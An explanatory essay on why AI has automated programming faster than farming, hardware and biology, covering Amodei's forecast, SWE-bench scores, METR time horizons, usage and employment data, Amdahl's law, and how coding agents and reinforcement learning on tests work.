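# Why AI automates coding faster than farming, hardware and biology

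## The claim that programming will be automated before farming, hardware and biology

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write much software code, while people still do most of the work of growing food, making machines and running laboratory experiments. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, predicted roughly this order in November 2024. He told an interviewer that programming would be one of the areas to change fastest, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* records two reasons.

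The first reason Amodei gave is that AI takes longer to disrupt skills that are further from the people who build it. His example was farming. He believed that AI would disrupt farming, and allowed that it might already have done so in some ways, but farming is very distant from the companies that make the models. In contrast, a large part of their staff programs every day. Amodei did not explain how this closeness speeds up disruption. Presumably engineers notice at once when a model writes bad code, know what good code would look like, and gain from fixing the problem. The argument is hard to test because programming also differs from farming in many other ways.

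His second reason was that in programming the model can "close the loop", both during training and in use. Once trained, a language model can work as a coding agent, which means it can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again on its own. If a program crashes, the error message goes straight back to the model.

The loop matters in training because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and its developers adjust it towards those that score well. This method needs a verifier to decide whether an attempt succeeded, which can be a test suite, a measurement or a human judge. For code, the verifier can be another program on the same computer, so a developer can check an enormous number of attempts without a human judge. Amodei contrasted this with hardware and biology. Engineers and biologists also get feedback, but somebody has to make the part or grow the cells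 first.

The two reasons lead to different predictions about how soon other kinds of work will change. If closeness is the deciding factor, farming could catch up once AI companies turn their attention to it. If the loop is the deciding factor, attention alone will not be enough, because a crop still takes a season to grow. In that case, software in industries far from AI, such as a shipping firm's accounting system, should also change nearly as fast as software inside an AI company.

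Amodei also had a commercial interest in the claim, because Anthropic sells models for coding. At the time of the interview, it supplied them to companies such as Cursor that build programming tools, and he said Anthropic was not trying to build such tools itself. By August 2025 it had one, Claude Code. This interest doesn't invalidate his arguments, but it is a reason to prefer outsiders' measurements to Anthropic's where both exist.

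### How the forecast turned out

Amodei said that models had gone from solving 3% of typical real-world programming tasks in January 2024 to 50% in October, and would probably reach at least 90% in another ten months. Earlier in the same interview, he had named the test as SWE-bench and estimated that the rise to 90% would take about a year.

SWE-bench consists of real problems from public Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model has to change the project's code to fix the problem. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a directory page on There's AI For That, the change counts as a success if it passes a hidden test suite, so the test suite is the verifier.

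The 3% and the 50% probably come from different sets of problems. The original SWE-bench has 2,294 problems, as Codesota's *SWE-bench* explains, while companies usually report results on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-filtered subset of 500. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* reproduces the first published results on the original set, where the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96%. Some of the steep rise during 2024 may therefore reflect the change of problems, and extrapolating from those two figures was an unreliable way to forecast.

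In August 2025, ten months after October 2024, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reported a score of 74.5%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% that same month and described the model as state of the art. The higher score was about five-eighths of the way from 50% to 90%.

Progress then seemed to stall. There's An AI For That lists 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, both reported by Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* called this a huge discontinuous jump and had not been sure such a score was possible.

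That appears to be the first published score above 90%. It came about eight months after Amodei's date, and R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) noted that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's figures for the model. Outside confirmation that models can score this high came later, in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which reports the evaluator's own runs. On 1 September 2026, it listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because there is almost nothing left to measure.

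The ten-month forecast was too early, though it had the direction right. Amodei had hedged it. He expected the curve to flatten as it neared 100%, said he did not know how long the rest would take, and gave 2026 or 2027 as a looser guess for when AI could do the code-writing part of most programmers' work. He also complained in advance about people who would quote his numbers without the caveats. The looser guess has held up well on test scores. But a score of 97% on SWE-bench may not mean that a model can do 97% of ordinary coding tasks, since the benchmark has flaws and, as Codesota notes, the leading models of August 2025 scored only about 23% on a stricter successor.

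### What people expected before

People suspected that desk work would be easier to automate than manual work long before language models existed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old child. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

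The usual explanation is that seeing, grasping and walking feel effortless because natural selection worked on them for many millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly and with effort. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. A programmer can write down the rules of checkers, but nobody can do the same for picking a ripe strawberry without bruising it.

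Like Amodei's claim, the paradox implies that farm work will be automated later than programming, but on different grounds. It does not explain why programming should be automated faster than law or accounting, which are also abstract desk work, or why progress is slow in chip design and biological theory. Amodei's two reasons, if they hold, would help to explain these differences.

The Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne (2013) arrived at something close to the opposite order. In *The Future of Employment*, they estimated the probability that computer-controlled equipment could take over each of 702 US occupations. They first labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

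They then described every occupation by nine ratings from O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. The ratings covered the abilities that they thought machines would find hardest: perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, for example, or work in cramped spaces), creative intelligence and social intelligence. A statistical model learned how the ratings went together with the labels and produced a probability for all 702 occupations. Some of the results for the fields that Amodei compared were these:

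| Field | Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Software developers, applications | 4.2% |
| Programming | Software developers, systems software | 13% |
| Programming | Computer programmers | 48% |
| Farming | Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 4.7% |
| Farming | Miscellaneous agricultural workers | 87% |
| Hardware | Computer hardware engineers | 22% |
| Hardware | Semiconductor processors | 88% |
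| Biology | Biochemists and biophysicists | 2.7% |
| Biology | Biological technicians | 30% |

Farm managers rate about as safe from automation as application developers, while field workers rate as highly replaceable. Hardware and biology show the same split between people who design or direct the work and people who carry it out.

The averages behind the estimates help to explain this. Occupations in the high-probability group needed more manual dexterity than those in the low-probability group (36 against 22 on O\*NET's ratings) but less originality (32 against 51). In these estimates, originality was associated with safety from automation and manual dexterity was not, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec.

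It is also hard to reconcile with parts of Frey and Osborne's own text. They wrote that the problems of perception and manipulation would probably not be fully solved within a decade or two. The same paper that gives the 4.2% figure says that even software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, because large databases of code would one day let algorithms learn to write programs from a human's specification. This fairly describes what language models went on to do.

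*Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, by the US policy institute American Action Forum, showed that the method had another weakness, which was that the statistical model sometimes contradicted the labels it had learned from. For instance, the experts had marked restaurant servers as a job that machines could not take over, but the model gave it a 94% chance of automation.

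Still, it is too early to call the estimates simply wrong. Frey and Osborne asked about whole occupations over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two, which has not run out. An occupation can also survive after machines take over much of its typing. Their number for software developers looks like a poor guide to which tasks AI would learn first, but it could still prove right as a forecast that the occupation will last.

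### Ability, use and effect

Some of the apparent disagreement between these forecasts comes from differences in terminology. Automation means a machine does a task that a person used to do, without a person doing it alongside. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. If a coding agent could write every function a programmer writes, but her employer forbids it, her job has high exposure but none of it has been automated.

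The speed of automation can mean how fast machines become able to do a task, how fast people adopt them, or how fast output or employment changes as a result. SWE-bench scores are evidence only about the first, and Amodei's argument about the loop is mostly about the first too. Programmers' closeness to AI development could also speed up adoption, because programmers who build a coding agent can use it in their own work the same day, while a farmer has to wait for a machine and then pay for it.

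A technology can exist long before it is widely used. Frey and Osborne deliberately left adoption out of their estimates, and said it would depend on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. According to historical work they cite, cotton production in the eighteenth century mechanised only in Britain at first, because wages there were high relative to the cost of machinery. They also cite evidence that farming mechanised further in areas that low-wage workers had left. Adoption of software can be delayed too. In 2011, they note, the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it.

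Use of AI can, in turn, grow faster than its effect on output. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive. For example, suppose an engineer spends 40% of her week writing code and AI cuts that time to nothing. Deciding what to build, checking it and talking to colleagues still take as long as before, so she needs 60% of the time for the same work, which makes her about 1.7 times as fast (1 divided by 0.6).

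Amodei expected something similar for jobs. Once AI does 80% of a coder's work, he said, the coder's day fills up with the remaining parts, such as designing the overall system, making sure the pieces fit together well and considering how the product feels to its users. He compared this to word processors, which made text easy to produce and share, so people could put more effort into the ideas. He expected programming to survive as a job for the next two to four years, with less line-by-line writing, but thought that AI would eventually do the rest too.

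In biology, the delay between AI gaining an ability and that ability having an effect may be even longer. Amodei acknowledged that even if AI invents treatments quickly, they have to go through clinical trials before patients can have them. He thought the current system was too slow and too conservative, but granted that some of its delays protect people and that it is hard to tell which ones do.

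## Choosing a measure of how fast work is being automated

How fast AI is automating a kind of work depends on the measure. By November 2026 the best models could reportedly complete software tasks that take a person a working week, at least where a program can check the result. People were already using AI for much of what computer programmers do. Yet in March 2026 unemployment in the occupations that use AI most had hardly changed. A product designer mainly needs to know what AI can do, while a workforce planner needs to know how far it reduces the need for people.

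### How METR measures ability

A widely shared measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025 and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses experts' estimates where it has no reliable times.

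The interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* gives examples of how long tasks take people. Guessing which of a few files contains a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal representations of words takes about eight hours.

The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time:

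P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its probability of success is 50%), and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that β averaged about 0.6 on METR's original tasks. At that value, each doubling of task length multiplies the ratio of failures to successes by about 1.8.

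For example, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. If the same curve held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, including very short ones. But the calculation shows why a 50% horizon can be a poor guide to work in which mistakes are hard to undo. A programmer can discard a bad attempt and run the model again, but it is harder to recover when a machine has crushed the fruit it was picking.

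The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish several times faster. The model's even chance of success is an average over tasks of about that length, and its chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from testers who start each task without knowing the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than experienced employees.

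Rein told Filan that METR started with software because the dangers it worries about most depend on software skills, AI developers concentrate on those skills, and a computer can check the results. He accepted the objection that AI may be much worse at work that AI developers have neglected. So the standard measure of AI ability comes from work where both of Amodei's reasons favour AI.

### Comparing other kinds of work

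In July 2025 METR extended its analysis from its own tasks to nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people. It fitted the same curve to scores that others had published. Where it had only a model's overall score, it assumed a β of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

On software and reasoning tasks, including school mathematics contests and difficult science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every 2 to 6 months. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

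METR had to calculate the driving figure differently. It used a website that collects owners' reports and app data to find the average distance between disengagements, which are moments when a driver takes over from the car. It converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to get the length of drive that has a 50% chance of finishing without a disengagement. A car that needed a driver to take over once an hour on average would have a horizon of about 42 minutes.

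Over three years, a difference in growth rate produces a very large difference in horizon. The software horizon, doubling every four months, would double nine times and become 512 times as long. The driving horizon, at 0.6 doublings a year, would double 1.8 times and become about 3.5 times as long. If both started at one hour, the software horizon would end at nearly 13 working weeks and the driving horizon at three and a half hours.

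The horizon for computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts it five to seven doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years, and it stays constant as long as both horizons grow at the same rate. The delay between software and driving, however, gets longer every year.

These projections depend heavily on the doubling time. Within METR's range for software and reasoning, a doubling time of six months gives a 64-fold increase in three years, and one of two months gives an increase of more than 260,000-fold. METR called the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy. Some of its figures for how long people take were rough. For one set of mathematics problems, the researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. The driving figures may overstate what the system can do if owners switch it on only where they expect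 it to work. They may also understate what self-driving cars can do, because METR could not get the data it needed on the robotaxi company Waymo, which it thought was probably far ahead of Tesla.

METR also expected every benchmark to be easier than real work in the same field. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so models can easily improve on them through reinforcement learning, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Computer use was the only field in the comparison with very short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. Progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field METR examined.

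Progress in software has since roughly followed the prediction. On a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the best measured horizons of 2026 at over ten hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the strongest models failed few of them.

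*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 24-fold from the 100 minutes in METR's 2025 comparison. That is between four and five doublings in roughly a year and a half, or about one every four months, although METR has changed its tasks during that period.

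### Whether the measure suits physical work

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found that this isn't true of questions about videos, where models did almost as well on long videos as on short ones. METR also treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

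By that rule, much physical work has a very short task length. Eight hours of strawberry picking repeats the same few seconds of work thousands of times. The hard parts are seeing the fruit, gripping it and almost never failing, and a longer time horizon in software is weak evidence that AI can do any of these.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test of computer use, gives some evidence that the problem is real. Five models did poorly on many tasks that people found short and routine, especially those that required timing an action to what was on the screen. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore concludes that trends from software carry over only partly to computer use.

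Even within software, the same proportional increase in the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes it risky to compare a field whose horizon is still within the 2-to-30-minute range with one whose horizon is already beyond it.

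METR's discussion of its 2025 results gives no trend for robots other than cars. The closest thing to one is in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, October 2026), which tested how well nine general-purpose language models could control a real two-armed robot. Each model made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. It could take up to 40 actions per attempt and got partial credit for completing some of the steps. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the attempts from video.

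Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%. Among models that set a new record on release, scores doubled every 53.9 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days. This rate can't be compared with software's doubling time, which is about twice as long, because software is measured by time horizon. A time horizon can keep doubling, whereas a score of 48% can double only once before it reaches the maximum. The trend also covers only models released from July to October 2026.

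The limit of 40 actions also affects the results. Leet and colleagues think that more actions would almost certainly have let the models complete more tasks, but that a robot that takes twenty minutes to do a simple job has little practical use. They describe a separate experiment with looser limits, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. Whether a language model counts as able to do a manual task therefore depends partly on how much time it is allowed.

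### Real work is harder than the tests

The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. METR had models design new tests of AI and asked its own staff to score them. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task involves physical work, so these results support the view that the speed of automation depends partly on how easily and reliably the work can be checked.

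OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of real research tasks at the company that agents completed on their own. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Success also varied by type of work, and some coding was still hard to automate, even at a company that builds coding agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

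We can use METR's curve to roughly compare these figures with its tests. With a β of 0.6, the October success rates imply a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with roughly 40 hours for the best models on METR's tasks. The implied horizon doubled about twice between March and October, or once every three to four months. On this estimate, AI is much less capable in OpenAI's real work than on the tests, but is improving at a similar rate.

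Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the gap between tests and real work is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses a higher standard of reliability and a shorter period than the estimate above, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Reliable performance may be improving more slowly than occasional success.

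The difference in level is less surprising. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real work often depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. An experienced employee who has that knowledge also finishes sooner than METR's testers, so the same work counts as a shorter task when measured by the employee's time. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

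### How much people use AI at work

In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called "observed exposure". Despite its name, it measures use rather than exposure. Anthropic began with the tasks that O\*NET lists for about 800 US occupations. An earlier study by Eloundou and others had rated whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. Anthropic used those ratings to identify the feasible tasks, then checked which of them appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude to count.

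Anthropic counts a task fully if people have handed it over to Claude completely, and as half if they use Claude as an assistant. It then averages these scores across the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the working time each task takes. If Claude helped with every task in a job but never did one alone, the job would score 50%.

Computer programmers scored highest, at about 75%, and data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and dishwashers, scored zero because their tasks came up too rarely in the data. Anthropic also listed pruning trees and operating farm machinery among the tasks that AI still could not do.

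Even across all computer and mathematical occupations, observed use covered only 33% of tasks, although the earlier ratings suggest that language models could speed up 94%. Anthropic suggests that the reasons include legal restrictions and the need for special software and for a person to check the work.

The main weakness is that all the usage data come from Claude. The measure misses accountants who use another company's model, and because Claude is especially popular for coding, it may exaggerate programmers' lead. It would also miss a robot that picks fruit without a language model, so robots need their own index. Rivière and Denain, of the research organisation Epoch AI, found that companies already use robots that navigate by themselves, for example to deliver food in several cities, but do not yet use autonomous robots for most industrial and household tasks. A score of zero in Anthropic's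 data is therefore good evidence that people seldom use Claude for a job, but much weaker evidence that the job is not being automated in other ways.

### Why faster coding may add little output

The earlier example of an engineer who becomes only about 1.7 times as fast when AI writes all her code illustrates Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. If a part takes up a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

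overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 30% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster. Coding then takes 3% of the original time and the other work still takes 70%, so the project takes 73% as long and goes 1.37 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast, so a much better coding model would hardly speed it up further.

The same calculation gives an upper limit on how much software can speed up physical work. If a plant breeder spends 10% of a project at a computer and the rest growing plants, software that did all the computer work instantly would make the project only 1.11 times as fast. But the law assumes that the project stays the same. If code becomes easier to produce, a team might try more designs or take on work it would otherwise have skipped, and the gain would then show up as more or better products instead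 of earlier ones.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that he could not see a renaissance of new software, even though people said they were starting many projects with Claude Code. Amodei replied that adoption takes time even when a tool is easy to install. Large companies have to get legal approval, change security permissions and rewrite old software, so they adopt it many months after small start-ups do. He added that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. Revenue is good evidence that customers value the product, but it doesn't measure how much more software they finish.

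Users' own opinions are not a much better measure. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. But METR found that open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them, as Filan recalled in his interview with Rein. The OpenAI researchers may be right about the agents' value, but their answers cannot replace a measurement of finished work.

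Some estimates for AI research are larger. Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 study in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic. By Amdahl's law, a doubling would require AI to have sped up activities that used to take at least half of the time, so in most projects it would have to help with much more than typing code. The published study is heavily redacted, so the claim is difficult for outsiders to check.

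### From lines of code to jobs

Amodei told Patel that people had misunderstood his predictions about coding because they confused quite different milestones. He put them in order:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
2. AI writes 100% of the lines.
3. AI does 90% of software engineers' tasks from start to finish, including testing features and setting up computers.
4. AI does 100% of the tasks that engineers have today.
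5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and some of its customers, but he called this a very weak criterion. Patel made a similar point about compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. In a sense, compilers have written all software for decades, and programmers kept their jobs. Amodei thought that engineers could still find work at the fourth step by managing AI and doing new, higher-level things, but he expected the 90% fall in demand to come eventually.

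Employment data from the first years of chatbots show nothing close to that. Anthropic used a large US government survey to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% with none. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Anthropic estimated that it could have detected a relative increase of about one percentage point, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

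Hiring of young workers may have slowed. The monthly rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was 14% lower on average after ChatGPT's release than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant. Anthropic found no such fall among older workers. It also cites payroll research by Brynjolfsson and others that found employment in exposed occupations had fallen by 6–16% in the same age group, mainly because employers were hiring more slowly. Unemployment figures can miss this slowdown because graduates who never find a first job may go back to university or stop looking.

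The US government projects slightly slower job growth in occupations with higher observed exposure. For every additional ten percentage points of exposure, projected employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 points lower. At that rate, programmers, whose exposure is 75%, would have about 4.5 points less growth than an occupation at zero. Ratings of what language models could do in theory had no such relationship with projected growth, which is a reason to give more weight to actual use when judging the risk to jobs.

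Anthropic's employment results combine programmers with customer service staff, financial analysts and other exposed workers, so they cannot show what has happened to programmers alone. The young people Anthropic counts as missing from exposed jobs may have kept their existing jobs or found different ones.

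## How a coding model writes, runs and corrects a program

When programming, an AI can act, observe the result and correct itself with no person in between. Amodei pointed out that this closed feedback loop works both while a coding agent is in use and during its training.

### Fixing one bug

Django, a popular Python toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The bug is one of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix. Django checked usernames against a pattern that ended in `$`. In Python, `$` matches at the end of a text and also just before a final line break, so these usernames passed. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

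A coding agent might get there like this:

1. It reads the bug report and searches the project for "UsernameValidator", which leads it to the right file.
2. It opens the file and finds two validators, one for unaccented English letters and one for other alphabets, each with its own copy of the pattern.
3. It writes a short test that gives both validators a name with a line break and expects them to reject it. The test fails, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
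4. It edits the first pattern and runs the test again. The error message now mentions only the second validator.
5. It edits the second pattern, and the test passes. It then runs the project's existing tests to see whether the change broke anything else.
6. It stops and hands back the change.

The model only writes text. At each step it writes a command, and an ordinary program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), the agent had only a few tools, which let it run any command in a terminal, replace lines in a file, search and open files, and submit its work.

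Earlier programming assistants suggested code and left the programmer to run it. A coding model now runs the code itself and uses the results to correct it. In *What's Easy Now?*, the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker compares this change to electronics, where a mediocre component inside a feedback loop can produce excellent output. Similarly, a model that often makes mistakes can still produce a working program if running the code reveals them in time to fix them.

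The weak point in this process is the model's decision to stop. In ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops when it judges that it has finished or needs more information, and the user then checks the work. SWE-bench instead checks the work with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the original program and should pass after the fix. Others already passed and should still pass, to check that the change broke nothing else.

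### What public code contributes

Before developers train a language model on tests, they train it to predict text in a huge collection that includes public code. To find out how much models memorize, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Given only the problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username fix, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced fixes to other bugs from memory. This makes the benchmark less trustworthy, but it also shows how much a model can learn about popular software before it runs any tests.

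Public code also supplies ready-made training tasks. Programmers on GitHub often publish a bug report, the change that fixed it and tests for the change, which together make one task. Golubev and colleagues started from a public collection of 21,336 such tasks, drawn from about 3,400 Python projects.

### Reinforcement learning on tests

A trial is one attempt at a task together with the check of its result. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers run several trials of the same task, each in its own isolated copy of the project. The tests give each attempt a score R, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then compares each score with the average of the group:

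A = (R − average R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

A is called the advantage. The training program makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the others. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

Suppose two of ten attempts pass. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure gets −0.5. If eight of ten pass, each success gets +0.5 and each failure gets −2. The model therefore learns more from each attempt with the less common outcome.

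If all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculated in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* how often a group of eight attempts is useless because all fail or all pass. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, this happens 43% of the time, and at 5% it happens 66% of the time. The knowledge from public code matters so much partly because a model that never solved any of the tasks would learn nothing from a pass-or-fail test.

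The method is also crude, because every step in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent finds the cause of a bug but then makes a typing error in the fix, training makes both the discovery and the error less likely. Developers compensate by running many trials. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that the developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder ran 20,000 of these isolated environments in parallel.

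### How much this training helps

Golubev and colleagues, mostly at the company Nebius AI, began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model that often failed because it wrote badly formatted commands. They kept 7,249 of the public tasks, removing those whose tests gave inconsistent results when run 50 times. They then had the model attempt each task ten times and trained it to imitate the 6,548 attempts that passed, about 9% of the total. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%. Reinforcement learning, again with ten attempts per task, raised it to 39.0%.

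Memorised answers probably don't explain most of this gain. On newer problems that the researchers had kept out of training, the score rose from 14.6% to 31.7%.

Mehta and colleagues started with a much stronger model, Kimi K2.7 Code. They used 1,700 tasks written by experts and gave partial credit, so that an attempt that passed 3 of 12 new checks scored 0.25. But if it broke anything that had worked before, it scored zero. By their settings, the whole run took roughly 14,000 attempts. It improved the model on all six of the tests they tried, including these five:

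| Test | What it asks for | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes that involve several files | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | New features in existing projects | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Longer and harder command-line tasks | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, built over several hours | 5.0% | 25.0% |

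The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that such tasks work. They also ran each test only once. When they tested the untrained model on DeepSWE, it scored 26.5% instead of the published 31.0%, so a difference of a few points can arise without any training. SWE-Marathon has only 20 tasks, of which the model solved one before training and five after. Still, the improvement across all the tests together is unlikely to be due to chance.

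The trained model seems to have learned mainly to finish its work. Before training, half of its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed at least 86% of the tests for the new feature. On one task with 20 requirements, it built nearly everything but failed 16 of 137 tests because it put two functions in the wrong place. After training, it passed all 137. It also got better at checking its work. When it had to write a program to decompress files but had no compressed files to test it on, it first wrote a compressor to make some.

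Such gains are not guaranteed. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training on about 4,000 software tasks that raised a model's SWE-bench Verified score only from 65.6% to 67.8%. After later stages of training, the released model scored 65.6% again. The number of tasks cannot explain the small gain, since Mehta and colleagues used fewer than half as many. Even in software, the developers found this kind of feedback resource-intensive, because each score required them to start an isolated computer environment and run a test suite after an attempt with tens or hundreds of steps.

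### What happens when the test makes mistakes

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent and a test perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, ten attempts will produce at least one right answer 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time. So a reliable test can make a poor coding model fairly good, but this takes more computing.

A model that misunderstands a problem once will probably misunderstand it again, so repeated attempts help less than they would if they were independent. The model trained by Golubev and colleagues solved 39.0% of problems on one attempt. Ten independent attempts at that rate would solve 99%, but the model solved 58.4% within ten.

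The calculation also changes if the test sometimes passes wrong answers. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. If the test passes every right answer, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If 20% of a model's attempts are right (p) and the test passes 5% of wrong answers (f), the test accepts 20 right answers and 4 wrong ones in every 100 attempts, so 83% of accepted answers are right. If the problems are harder and p is only 2%, the same test accepts 2 right answers and 4.9 wrong ones on average, so only 29% are right. More attempts don't improve that share. To raise it to 90%, the test could pass at most about one in 440 wrong answers.

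A test that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones. The same problem affects training. If 2% of a model's programs are correct, and the test passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones, 71% of the programs the model learns from as successes would be wrong.

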